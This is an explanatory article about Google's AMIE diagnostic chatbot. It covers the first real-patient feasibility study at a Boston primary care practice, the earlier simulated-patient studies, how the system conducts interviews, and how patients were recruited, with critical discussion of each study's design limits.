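# Google's AMIE chatbot and its first study with real patients: interviews before doctor visits at a Boston clinic

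## What was tested and what happened

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research chatbot for medical conversations. Between April and November 2025, it interviewed patients of a Boston primary care practice by text chat, up to five days before they saw a clinician about a new complaint. Google's earlier AMIE studies had used trained actors playing patients from written scenarios. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which appeared first as a preprint, before journal review, and later in the medical journal The Lancet. The team came from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the teaching hospital that the practice belongs to. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

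The appointments were urgent care visits, meaning prompt appointments at the patient's own practice for a new problem that was not an emergency. In the United States, "urgent care" often refers to a walk-in centre instead. Each patient saw a primary care provider (PCP), who could be an attending physician (fully trained), a resident (a doctor still in specialty training) or a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe). If the patient's regular PCP had no opening that day, the clinic gave the appointment to another PCP.

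The chat replaced no part of the visit. Patients still saw the PCP they had booked with, and the PCP still made the decisions.

### Why put an interview before the visit

The usual argument for chatbots like AMIE starts from a shortage of primary care physicians. Brodeur and colleagues describe one in virtually every country, along with heavier workloads, an ageing population and a surge in burnout. Visits are short, and the clinician spends part of each one finding out what happened to the patient. That part often goes badly. The team cites research from 1998 and 1999 on physicians who missed key elements of the patient's story and interrupted within seconds. Those studies are old, but the complaint is still familiar.

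A chatbot can ask the same questions days ahead, while the patient types at home at their own pace. Many clinics already send a questionnaire through their online portal for this purpose. Some of the Boston patients told interviewers that they preferred the chat to a checklist because it gave the PCP a specific description of their complaint. They also said they had joined partly to organize their thoughts before a short appointment.

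It is still unclear whether AMIE could save clinicians' time. In this study it used more physician time, because a physician supervised every chat. The hope is that a later version could work with less supervision, and the study was an early step towards finding out.

### One patient, from booking to chart review

Ruth is an invented patient. She is 46, and her right heel has hurt for three weeks. She contacts the clinic on Monday. The staff decide she does not need emergency care and book her for Thursday. She agrees to join the study.

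On Tuesday she opens the chat on her laptop. She can't use a phone because she also has to share her screen over a video call with the AI supervisor, a hospital physician who reads along with the camera off. The supervisor can interrupt the conversation (a "safety stop") under any of four criteria the team set in advance, such as a risk of clinical harm.

AMIE asks Ruth what the trouble is and then takes a history by asking the questions a clinician would use to find out what is wrong. It asks when the pain started, whether it is worst with her first steps in the morning or after a day on her feet, whether she has taken up running, and whether she has any numbness. It also asks about her other illnesses, her medicines and her family's medical history. AMIE has no fixed script. It bases each question on the explanations it is currently considering and what Ruth has not yet told it, so her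 answers affect what it asks next. Pain on getting out of bed suggests plantar fasciitis, an irritation of the band of tissue under the foot. A sudden jump in running mileage would make a hairline fracture of the heel bone worth pursuing.

Those explanations form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could account for the complaint. Ruth's list might put plantar fasciitis first, a stress fracture second and a trapped nerve third. Towards the end of the chat, AMIE shows her the list, worded as possibilities to raise with her PCP. If she asks, it also suggests next steps the PCP may want to discuss. Then the supervisor comes back on the call, corrects anything AMIE got wrong and deals with her questions.

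AMIE also writes a management plan, which lists the tests, treatments and follow-up it proposes. For a sore heel, the plan could include stretches, a cushioned insole, a painkiller for bad days, and an X-ray only if six weeks of these measures don't help. Neither Ruth nor her PCP ever sees the plan. The researchers store it to compare with the PCP's own.

Before Thursday, research staff email the PCP the chat transcript and an automatic summary. A PCP who has found time to read them can start by checking Ruth's story instead of asking for it from scratch. The PCP can also open her electronic health record and examine her foot, which AMIE could not do. Pain when someone squeezes the heel bone from both sides suggests a fracture, but a chatbot can at best ask Ruth to try this herself.

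Eight weeks after the visit, three internists (specialists in adult medicine) review Ruth's record, including any later tests and specialists' notes, and settle on a final diagnosis. The team checks AMIE's list against that diagnosis. If the heel got better and Ruth never came back, the record may contain little more than the PCP's original opinion, which then becomes the final diagnosis. Separately, three physicians from a panel of eight clinical evaluators grade the conversation. They also rate the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the PCP without knowing which is which.

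### The main results

According to the preprint, the supervisors made no safety stops in 100 conversations. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, placing it in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. The clinical evaluators rated AMIE's and the PCPs' diagnoses and plans as similar in overall quality, but found the PCPs' plans more practical and cost-effective. Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat. In 33 of the 44 cases where PCPs had seen the transcript or summary and completed a survey, they found the material helpful for preparing.

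### What a single-arm feasibility study can show

The Boston study was a feasibility study, meant mainly to learn whether a clinic can run the procedure at all. It had one arm, or group of participants who all get the same thing, so every participant chatted with AMIE before the visit. A trial meant to find out whether AMIE improves care would have at least two arms and would randomly assign patients either to chat with AMIE first or to go straight to the visit.

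One arm is enough for that purpose. The team could see whether patients finish the interview, whether the software works reliably, whether the transcript reaches the PCP in time, and whether any problem is common enough to show up in a small sample. Rare harm is harder to detect. A mishap that occurs in one conversation in a hundred has a better than one-in-three chance of never appearing in a run of 100. The team chose that number to suit the number of patients the clinic sees and to match the earlier studies with actors, not to detect rare events.

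The study's design cannot show that anything went better because of AMIE. PCPs found the material helpful in 33 of 44 cases, but the study has no matching figure for visits that followed a nurse's phone call or a well-made paper form, and the form might have scored just as well. Patients' attitudes also changed, but they answered the second survey after talking to both the chatbot and the supervising physician, so the physician may account for some of the goodwill.

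The study compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the PCPs for the same patients, all of whom had chatted with AMIE. The team had sent AMIE's list of diagnoses to the PCPs before the visit. This comparison helps assess the quality of the diagnoses and plans, but the study had no second arm to show how patients would have fared without the chat.

In March 2026, Google's own researchers acknowledged in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) that without controlled comparisons, the study does not support quantitative claims about efficacy relative to the clinic's usual practice. The company's second post, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), has a bolder title, though hedged with "could", because a single-arm study cannot measure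 improvement. The preprint's evidence on relationships comes mostly from interviews with 20 patients and with the ten PCPs who had the most patients in the study. The PCPs described patients who arrived better organised, and said that they built rapport faster. These impressions are useful and would be reasonable to test in a trial with a second arm.

### When the results came out

The last patients took part in November 2025. The preprint appeared on 9 March 2026, and Google published its first post on 11 March. The Lancet published the peer-reviewed article on 8 October 2026, and Google published its second post the same day.

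The Lancet article is the version of record, and it matches the preprint on several headline results. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a British news report on the Lancet article, gives the same 75% for the first three entries, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the same 33 of 44. The versions differ on how often supervisors stepped in. In the preprint, they spoke up to clarify or correct something on three occasions, but Live Well News reported from the Lancet version that they corrected or added to as many as six chats. The Lancet article also says, in a sentence quoted by Hits Radio, that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

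### 100 patients or 98

One hundred patients finished the chat with AMIE, and 98 of them went on to their appointments, which is why some accounts of the study give 100 patients and others 98. The team had decided in advance to stop recruiting at 100 completed conversations or 200 consenting patients, whichever came first. Of the two patients who missed their appointments, one had a telehealth visit booked but was not in Massachusetts at the time, and the clinic had to cancel because of a state law. The other's symptoms had gone away. Brodeur and colleagues later checked both records and found that each patient had since followed up with their PCP and had come to no harm from the missed visit.

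Two patients had no visit, so there was no PCP diagnosis or plan to compare with AMIE's, and the team left them out of the analysis. The count of safety stops covers 100 conversations, while the accuracy figures and the evaluators' ratings cover 98 patients. The difference hardly affects the results, since one patient changes a percentage by about one point.

Live Well News reports that 114 patients enrolled. This is everyone who signed the consent form and started a session with AMIE, including the 14 whose sessions did not count as complete under the study's rules.

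## How AMIE was tested on patient actors

Most of the strong claims about AMIE are still based on tests with actors, including the claims in two papers that came out after the clinic preprint.

### The simulated examination

The tests follow the format of the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools and licensing bodies use around the world. A candidate moves through a series of timed stations. At each one, an actor plays a patient from a written case, the candidate takes a history or explains a treatment, and an examiner marks the performance against a checklist.

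Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, would make a good OSCE case. The actor's sheet would give her age, how the pain began and what to answer if the candidate asks about running. The examiner's sheet would list plantar fasciitis as the correct diagnosis, the acceptable alternatives, and the tests and treatments a good candidate should propose.

Google moved the exam online in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), and the later studies adapted this format. Each actor played the same case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a PCP, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the PCPs had instructions not to reveal whether they were human. The actor ended each chat within 20 minutes and then rated it, while AMIE or the PCP filled in a form with three to ten ranked diagnoses and a plan.

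Three specialists in the relevant field then read the transcripts and forms. They had the answer sheet but were not told who had written what. Their rating questions, which the team calls axes, came largely from existing tools, such as a British exam for physicians and a questionnaire that British patients fill in about their doctors. The axes range from the accuracy of the diagnosis to whether the patient felt at ease.

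### The first study, by text chat

The first study had 159 cases, 20 PCPs and 20 actors in Canada and India, and 33 specialist raters. The specialists rated AMIE significantly better than the PCPs on 30 of 32 axes, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The PCPs did not come out ahead on any axis. The three axes without a clear difference were whether the advice to escalate was appropriate, whether the text was free of invented facts, and how well the interviewer acknowledged mistakes.

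*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, first reported the study with 149 cases and AMIE ahead on 28 and 24 axes. The journal version has ten more cases, apparently those about patients with no new illness to find, such as someone whose constipation has already cleared up. Even so, nearly every case involved a disease, although the team acknowledges that most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out.

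The counts of axes are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the axes concern empathy and communication, where the PCPs were at a disadvantage. They rarely talk to patients by live text chat, and they had only two practice sessions. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which may have looked like extra care. These ratings don't show that AMIE is kinder than a physician in a room with a patient.

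AMIE's lead in diagnosis is harder to explain away. It was more accurate than the PCPs even when only the first diagnosis on each list counted, so its lead did not come only from having longer lists. The PCPs listed about five diagnoses on average, and AMIE listed more, which gave it more chances to include the right one.

To find out where AMIE's lead came from, Tu and colleagues had it diagnose from transcripts of the PCPs' chats. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own chats, and more accurate than the PCPs'. So the PCPs had asked good enough questions, but AMIE had made better use of the answers. An automatic grader scored this comparison, so I would treat the finding as rough.

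In the Boston study, AMIE's main job was to ask the questions. The simulation suggested that AMIE could collect a history about as good as a PCP's before the PCP enters the room, but it gave no reason to expect a better one.

### Difficult published cases

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE as an aid to clinicians, without any patient conversations. The study used 302 case reports from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series known for hard diagnoses. Each case went to two clinicians from a group of 20, who each wrote a differential diagnosis unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, while the other used those tools and AMIE.

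The measure was top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries on the list.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in first ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

AMIE improved clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses mostly below the first entry. For the first entry, it helped hardly more than search did. The median list length also rose from six diagnoses unaided to seven with search and eight with AMIE, which may account for some of the gain in the last column. Clinicians with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, so they must have passed over some of its correct suggestions or not asked the questions that would have produced them. They typically asked it only two questions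 per case.

McDuff and colleagues call these cases "diagnostic puzzles" and warn against inferring much from them about ordinary practice. Each case came with all the relevant facts already collected and written up, and few urgent care patients have diseases as rare as those in the series.

### Photographs, heart tracings and lab reports

A rash is hard to describe in a text chat, so Saab, Freyberg and colleagues built a version of AMIE that could request and interpret images during the conversation (*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, 2025). Actors uploaded smartphone photos of skin, ECG tracings (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and documents such as lab reports.

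The study compared AMIE with 19 primary care physicians on 105 cases, using the same chat window for both. The team picked ambiguous images and wrote each case so that neither the image nor the history was enough by itself. For half of the ECG and document cases, they photographed a computer screen with a phone to imitate the poor pictures that patients send. Eighteen specialists rated AMIE better than the physicians on 7 of 9 criteria for handling the images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other criteria.

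These choices made the test harder and more realistic. But the skin photos and ECGs came from public datasets, and the team wrote the stories around them afterwards, so a story may not match what happened to the real patient.

The clinic version of AMIE grew out of this system, though the Boston patients met it as a text chat.

### Disease over several visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) tested AMIE on what a doctor does after diagnosis. The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India on 100 cases written for the study. Each case ran over three visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. AMIE and the physicians could both consult a library of 627 British clinical guidelines.

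Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit, compared with 72% for the PCPs. At the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The widest gap was in the precision of treatment, with 96% for AMIE and 62% for the PCPs at the first visit. A precise plan names the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days, rather than just recommending an antibiotic.

The team also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, which pharmacists checked. When both could use drug reference material, AMIE scored 58% on the harder questions and the PCPs scored 48%. Their scores on the easier questions did not differ significantly, and both were below 75%.

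Nature Asia wrote in a press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that AMIE and a second medical system, MIRA, "perform at least as well as physicians". Outside experts were more guarded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, a collection of comments for journalists. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, praised the randomised and blinded design but objected that the ratings depend heavily on agreement with guidelines, which the team had built AMIE to look up and organise its answers around. Physicians don't work under that constraint. She added that many of AMIE's gains were in precision and completeness, with less sign of a difference in clinical correctness.

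I think Jacko is right about the lopsided comparison but only partly right about correctness. The specialists also judged AMIE's treatments appropriate much more often than the PCPs' (87% against 66% at the first visit). But the reference answers for the cases followed the same guidelines, so it is hard to separate "appropriate" from "in line with the guidelines". The PCPs may also have known the British guidelines less well, although they could read them without a time limit after each chat.

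The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, doubted that such close agreement with guidelines is desirable. He argued that guidelines are written for most patients and don't account for one person's fears, costs or past experience, and that many of them rest more on expert opinion than on evidence. He gives AMIE's alignment with guidelines as 100%, against 86% for the PCPs, but those figures are for treatments backed by an explicit reference to a guideline at the third visit. For treatments that agreed with the guidelines, the AMIE paper reports 97% and 79%, which doesn't affect his argument.

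Topol also complained that the visits were about two days apart, when real follow-up visits are weeks apart. Liévin and colleagues point out that the short gap probably helped the PCPs, who had less time to forget the patient.

### Video consultations

An obvious objection to all these results is that physicians don't normally work by text chat. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* with a version of AMIE that talks and watches the patient over a video call. Ten PCPs and AMIE each saw 15 actors in 100 cases, and another 20 PCPs rated the consultations.

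AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the PCPs. It listed the correct diagnosis among its first three in 98% of cases, compared with 90% for the PCPs, but this difference was not significant. AMIE earned 83% of the points on checklists written for each case, and the PCPs earned 68%. Consultations took about nine minutes for both.

AMIE's largest lead over the PCPs was in guiding patients through a physical examination, such as moving a sore shoulder in front of the camera, where it scored 72% and they scored 39%. The PCPs tended to rely on questions instead, perhaps because they are used to examining people in person. It is unclear how much the extra examination would help a real patient. A text-only version of AMIE in the same study diagnosed about as well as the video version.

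So AMIE kept its lead when the PCPs moved to a more familiar medium, which weakens the idea that text chat explained the whole lead. But unlike in a normal video visit, the PCPs had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show, which must have hurt their rapport with the actors. AMIE's voice also sounded synthetic, so the actors could probably tell which consultations were with AMIE.

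In separate automated tests, AMIE did poorly on some visual signs, scoring 24% on tremor, 29% on mood and facial expression, and 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes. The main study left out conditions that actors cannot imitate, including skin disease.

### Actors again, after the clinic study

Palepu (2026) announced the video results for Google in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* on 11 August, five months after the clinic preprint. Like the June paper, the video study used no real patients. In his comments on the June paper for the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected to the return to simulation after the clinic study. He noted that doctors in the clinic had produced more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE, a finding the June paper did not address.

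The publication dates are a little misleading here, as the language models underneath AMIE show.

| Study | Published | Language model | Patients | Medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tu and colleagues | January 2024 (preprint), April 2025 | PaLM 2 | Actors | Text |
| Saab and colleagues | May 2025 (preprint) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Actors | Text, images, documents |
| Brodeur and colleagues | March 2026 (preprint) | Gemini 2.5 | Real patients | Text |
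| Liévin and colleagues | June 2026 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Actors | Text, three visits |
| Nagda and colleagues | August 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Actors | Video or text |

The June paper describes an older system than the one used in the clinic. Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, dated the work to about two years before publication, so its use of actors reflects slow publication more than a retreat from real patients. Xing's complaint still has some merit, because the paper calls for feasibility studies with patients without discussing what the Boston study had found about AMIE's plans. The video study was new work, and Google again chose actors. That is defensible for a system its own developers consider unready for clinical use.

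Xing also asked how much of AMIE's advantage comes from its specialised components. On the medicines questions, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about as well, although they were given the relevant drug labels and AMIE had to find them. Liévin and colleagues report that, in simulated conversations, the components added around the model improved history taking with Gemini 1.5 Flash but did little or nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older studies may therefore be a poor guide to how much these components contribute now. Other groups can't easily check, because Google has not released the system. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre considered that reason enough not to rely on it.

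### What a script leaves out

An actor playing Ruth knows which facts matter because they are in the script. The real Ruth might not mention that she has started jogging to work, because she sees no connection with her heel. Oliver made this point about the June papers, saying that patients may not recognise which symptoms are important, may struggle to describe them, or may not realise that an experience is a symptom. (Oliver declared past consultancy fees from Google DeepMind and a current research project with the company as a partner.) The Boston study did test this, since its patients had no script. They gave AMIE lower ratings than the actors had.

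Real patients also know, or at least suspect, what they are talking to. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were chatting with an AI gave poorer descriptions of their symptoms. Tests with actors largely hide this effect, because the script gives an actor the same facts either way. The Boston patients knew that AMIE was an AI, so any loss of detail would have affected its diagnoses.

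In a simulation, whoever writes the case decides the correct diagnosis beforehand and includes clues that lead to it. The Boston team had to infer the diagnosis from patients' records, which is a weaker standard in some cases but the kind available in real medical practice. The mix of complaints also depended on which patients came to the clinic and met the study's entry rules.

In the clinic study, the PCPs did not have to use unfamiliar text chat. They saw patients in their usual way and could examine them. AMIE still communicated by text. Its work with photographs, repeated visits and video has so far been tested only with actors, as has a version that withholds its advice until a physician has reviewed it.

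Unlike the actors, the Boston patients had real symptoms and reasons to be anxious. But clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the team excluded mental health complaints because no earlier simulation had tested AMIE on them. A frightened patient with chest pain, or someone in a mental health crisis, would be a much harder test of AMIE's conversational skills than most of the participants were.

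In simulated conversations for the first study, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient had low English literacy. The Boston study admitted only patients whose records listed English as their primary language, so it could provide little evidence on whether that weakness persists.

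## How AMIE conducts an interview

In the Boston study, AMIE ran Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose language model, inside a program that kept notes on each patient and used them to choose the next question. Saab and colleagues had built this design for the version of AMIE that interprets photographs and lab reports, and Brodeur and colleagues adapted it for interviews before a visit.

### A general model without medical fine-tuning

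Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on examples from one field. Google fine-tuned the first AMIE on simulated consultations, but the clinic version relied on prompts, the written instructions that the program sends to the model along with the conversation. The model's medical knowledge came from its general training, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro included information up to January 2025. The team also switched on the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies.

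Saab and colleagues had fine-tuned an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared the fine-tuned and unmodified versions in simulated conversations. Fine-tuning made diagnoses significantly more accurate in cases with ECGs, but not in cases with skin photos or clinical documents. Its effect on management plans is unclear, because the paper's text reports worse plans for the ECG cases and a figure caption reports better ones. The team kept the general model, partly so that it could switch to a newer one without repeating the training.

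### The notes AMIE keeps

Brodeur and colleagues call the notes AMIE's internal state. The notes contain a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. AMIE updates them throughout the conversation, and the patient never sees them.

According to Saab and colleagues, the program has the model update the summary after a patient's message. The summary covers the complaint, the symptoms the patient has and doesn't have, past illnesses, medicines, family history and travel, and it lists missing items in order of priority. The program then has the model check whether there is enough information for a reasonable list of diagnoses. If not, the model writes a question to fill in a missing item or resolve a doubt about the list. AMIE starts the list only after the first few exchanges, so that it has some basic facts to work from.

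Ruth, the invented patient from earlier, has typed that her right heel has hurt for three weeks and is worst when she gets out of bed. Those symptoms fit plantar fasciitis, but she hasn't yet described her recent activity, which could make a stress fracture more likely. So AMIE's next question is, "Have you been walking, running or standing more than usual over the past two months?" Ruth answers, "I started jogging to work about five weeks ago. The heel loosens up after a few steps, then aches again in the evening."

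| Part of the notes (invented) | Before the question | After the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Woman, 46, right heel pain for three weeks, worst on getting up | Also: began jogging five weeks ago; pain eases with walking and returns in the evening |
| Working list | 1. Plantar fasciitis 2. Trapped nerve 3. Stress fracture | 1. Plantar fasciitis 2. Stress fracture 3. Trapped nerve |
| Missing information | Change in activity; numbness; medicines | Pain at night or at rest; numbness; medicines |
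| Draft plan | Stretches, cushioned insole | Also: a break from running; X-ray if the pain persists |

Because Ruth jogs, AMIE ranks a stress fracture above a trapped nerve as a possible cause of her heel pain. Whether the pain continues at night or at rest is now relevant, since that would support a fracture, so AMIE next asks whether the heel hurts when she is lying down. A paper questionnaire could include both questions, but every patient with a sore heel, or every patient whatever their complaint, would have to answer them.

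Saab and colleagues published two examples of these notes, from conversations with actors. In one, a woman has itchy red spots on her hands, and the notes list scabies first, then lice and contact dermatitis. They also list a photo of the rash as missing information, so AMIE asks for one. The photo shows the spots in a line, and AMIE upgrades scabies from suspected to probable. It then asks whether her husband, who is also itching, has a similar rash. In the clinic AMIE had only text, so it would have had to ask the patient to describe the spots.

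In the second example, the notes on a tired patient with a family history of thyroid disease list "weight gain" as missing information, next to the fact that she has gained 4 kg. A language model writes these notes, and they can contain contradictions like this.

### Whether the notes help

Saab and colleagues expected explicit notes and phases to give them more control over the conversation and better diagnoses than a long, careful prompt would. They tested this in simulated conversations, running Gemini 2.0 Flash once with the whole framework and once with only instructions for the relevant medical field.

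| Simulated cases | Correct diagnosis first, instructions only | Correct diagnosis first, full framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical documents | 89% | 98% |
| Skin photos (PAD-UFES-20 dataset) | 75% | 84% |
| Skin photos (SCIN dataset) | 49% | 54% |
| ECGs | 20% | 28% |

The framework affected the questions much less. The score for gathering information rose by 0.17 points on a five-point scale in the document cases and by 0.05 or less in the others. In the document cases, the share of conversations with invented facts rose from zero to 4%.

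This is fairly weak support for using the framework in Boston, where AMIE's main job was gathering information. The simulated cases all came with an image or a document, and the model tested on them was a generation older. Liévin and colleagues later found that added components did little or nothing for history taking with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also suggests that newer models may need less help. The Boston study did not compare AMIE with a plainly prompted Gemini, so nobody knows how much the notes contributed there.

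### The five phases

Saab and colleagues divided the conversation into three phases: history taking, diagnosis and management, and follow-up questions. Brodeur and colleagues used five, each with its own prompts and internal logic. They describe each phase's purpose but give few exact rules for moving to the next, so the account of the transitions below relies partly on the earlier paper.

During intake, AMIE greets the patient, tries to put them at ease, and asks for their main complaint and basic details such as age. It uses these answers to start taking the patient's history.

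**History taking.** AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and background, choosing its questions as in Ruth's example. This phase ends when the model determines that it can list reasonable diagnoses. Clinicians who commented on the earlier system preferred a thorough history even when the model had reached the right answer quickly, because they worried about premature conclusions.

**Diagnostic validation.** AMIE now asks questions that could count for or against the diagnoses on its list. It might ask Ruth about tingling in the sole of her foot, which would support a diagnosis of a trapped nerve. It also summarises what it has understood and invites corrections, so Ruth can say that the pain is in her right heel if AMIE has written left. In the earlier design, the model makes a second decision here, on whether the evidence is good enough to present the list.

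**Delivering the assessment.** AMIE presents the possible diagnoses. The version for actors listed five to ten conditions, explained the evidence for each and then gave a management plan. For real patients, the team had AMIE add disclaimers and word everything tentatively.

In the wrap-up phase, AMIE checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the chat. It can still change its assessment in some cases, though Brodeur and colleagues don't specify which new facts trigger a revision. Saab and colleagues had found their phases too rigid to handle new information late in the chat, such as a patient mentioning an allergy after hearing the plan, and the clinic version's ability to revise looks like a response to that problem.

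The same model writes the list and decides whether it has asked enough questions, which is the weak point in this sequence. If it settles on the wrong explanation early, it may also conclude too early that nothing important is missing. The program logged AMIE's reasoning and list after each turn, which later let the team compare AMIE's confidence with its accuracy.

### What the patient and the PCP received

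The transcript and summary gave the PCP the same possible diagnoses that the patient had seen in the chat. Only the evaluators saw the management plan.

In practice, this plan and the conversation were not fully separate, because AMIE also gave some patients next steps in the chat, as Hits Radio reports. If Ruth had asked whether she needed an X-ray, her PCP could have read AMIE's answer in the transcript. Some PCPs may therefore have seen part of the stored plan's advice.

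The team also kept AMIE's reasoning from the PCPs, mainly because it was too long to read before an appointment.

### How the team tuned the prompts

Brodeur and colleagues adjusted the prompts and phases using practice conversations with simulated patients and feedback from clinicians. A simulated patient is a second language model playing the patient, so developers can test each change in many conversations without hiring actors. The preprint does not report the number of clinicians, conversations or rounds of revision, and it gives no examples of the changes.

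Saab and colleagues describe such a set-up for the earlier version. Gemini first wrote a scenario with the patient's symptoms, worries and likely questions, and some details to reveal only when asked. The scenario left out the diagnosis. One copy of the model then played AMIE, and another played the patient and was instructed to answer truthfully in short, casual messages. A third copy was given the correct diagnosis and graded the conversation on accuracy, information gathering, the management plan and invented facts.

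Because Gemini was grading Gemini, the team checked its grades against specialists' ratings from the first AMIE study. On the three qualities they checked (information gathering, plans and invented facts), its ranking of conversations matched a specialist's about as often as a second specialist's did. The grader is therefore reasonable for choosing between two prompts, but less so for deciding whether either is good enough for a clinic.

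The simulated patients are a bigger limitation. The team varied their personalities, backgrounds and wording, and AMIE's scores hardly changed. But simulated patients are instructed to tell the truth and have a complete scenario to consult, so they are easier to interview than a real patient who misremembers when the pain began. Prompts that work well with simulated patients may need more work for real ones, which is a good reason to have clinicians read the conversations too.

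### The switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash

The first 50 conversations ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By then AMIE had become slow to reply, which Brodeur and colleagues attributed to limited computing capacity on their research system. They switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, and the delays became shorter.

The change of model also means that the study tested two versions of AMIE, one using Pro and the other Flash. The team expected the change to reduce quality only minimally, but the preprint does not report separate results for each model. For example, the final diagnosis came first on AMIE's list for 55 of 98 patients. If each model had interviewed 49 patients, that total could include 30 from Pro and 25 from Flash, or the reverse.

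Separate figures would be useful, but with 49 patients per model, first-place accuracy would have to differ by around 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The comparison would also be less reliable because patients were not randomly assigned to a model. The Flash patients came later, and the team raised the payment for taking part midway through the study, which may have changed who volunteered.

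Splitting the safety record by model also leaves only about 50 conversations without a safety stop for each, so a rare problem would be even easier to miss.

The pooled figures still describe the service that the clinic's patients received over those months, but they are a poor guide to how either model would perform by itself.

### Unpublished prompts and code

Google has not published AMIE's code or the prompts used to run the interviews. Brodeur and colleagues say this is because the software depends on Google's internal systems and because unmonitored use of a medical chatbot could be unsafe. The preprint includes only two full prompts, which were used to rewrite diagnoses and plans in a common style before the evaluators rated them.

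Both Gemini models were available to outside developers, and the two papers describe the notes and phases well enough for another group to build a similar system, though not an identical one. The exact wording of the prompts affects the model's questions and when they end, so if the copy produced different results, they would be hard to interpret. The safety argument is also stronger for the code than for the prompts, since anyone can already ask a general chatbot to take a medical history.

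Newer models, which the video version of AMIE already used, have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. A clinic adopting AMIE now would probably get a more capable model, but the Boston patients never tested that model, and its prompts may need tuning again.

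## Recruiting patients and clinicians

Healthcare Associates, the Boston practice, has about 40,000 patients, 56 attending physicians, 110 residents and 15 nurse practitioners. The 98 patients in the final analysis were not a random sample of its patients, because they had to meet the entry criteria, agree to chat with an AI while a physician watched, and get the software to work.

### The entry rules

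To take part, patients had to be at least 18, already belong to the practice, and have an urgent care visit booked, in person or by telehealth, for one main complaint. Their record had to list English as their primary language, and they needed an account on the practice's online portal and a device other than a phone, such as a laptop or desktop. The clinic's triage staff had to have already decided that they did not need emergency care. The team excluded patients known to be pregnant and anyone with a mental health complaint.

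Brodeur and colleagues attribute the pregnancy rule to constraints from the hospital's ethics board. The mental health rule is due to a gap in the simulations, and the phone rule to the need for screen sharing.

The preprint gives no reasons for the other rules, but some are easy to guess. The team sent its invitations through the portal, so a patient without an account would not have received one. Excluding emergencies was an obvious precaution with an untested chatbot. The language rule may have been for the supervisors, who had to follow every chat live.

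The study also did not accept follow-up visits or visits to join the practice, according to MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, a copy of the study's public registry entry. Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, would have qualified on her first visit about it, but not if she had been coming back about the same heel, had also wanted to discuss her migraines, or had owned only a phone.

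### Invitations and payments

A research coordinator checked the clinic's bookings every day and sent eligible patients an information sheet through the portal. The sheet explained the risks and stated that their decision would not affect their care. The team then phoned them, and those who said yes received an online consent form. Syfrah (2025), another site that republishes trial registrations, lists the patients as a "non-probability sample", which means the team did not choose them at random.

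Patients could earn $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview about it. Recruitment was slower than the team expected, so midway through the study the team raised the payments to $50, presumably for each part, since the two already totaled $50.

Slow recruitment is itself a result in a feasibility study, and the registration describes recruitment as the primary endpoint. Its implications for ordinary use are unclear. A clinic that adopted AMIE would probably not pay patients to use it, which would lower uptake. But it might also drop the consent form and the video call, and patients could then use their phones.

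### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. The preprint gives the counts below.

| Stage | Patients | As a share of 1,452 visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed by phone | 140 | 9.6% |
| Completed the consent form | 120 | 8.3% |
| Started the session with AMIE | 114 | 7.9% |
| Finished the chat | 100 | 6.9% |
| Attended the visit | 98 | 6.7% |

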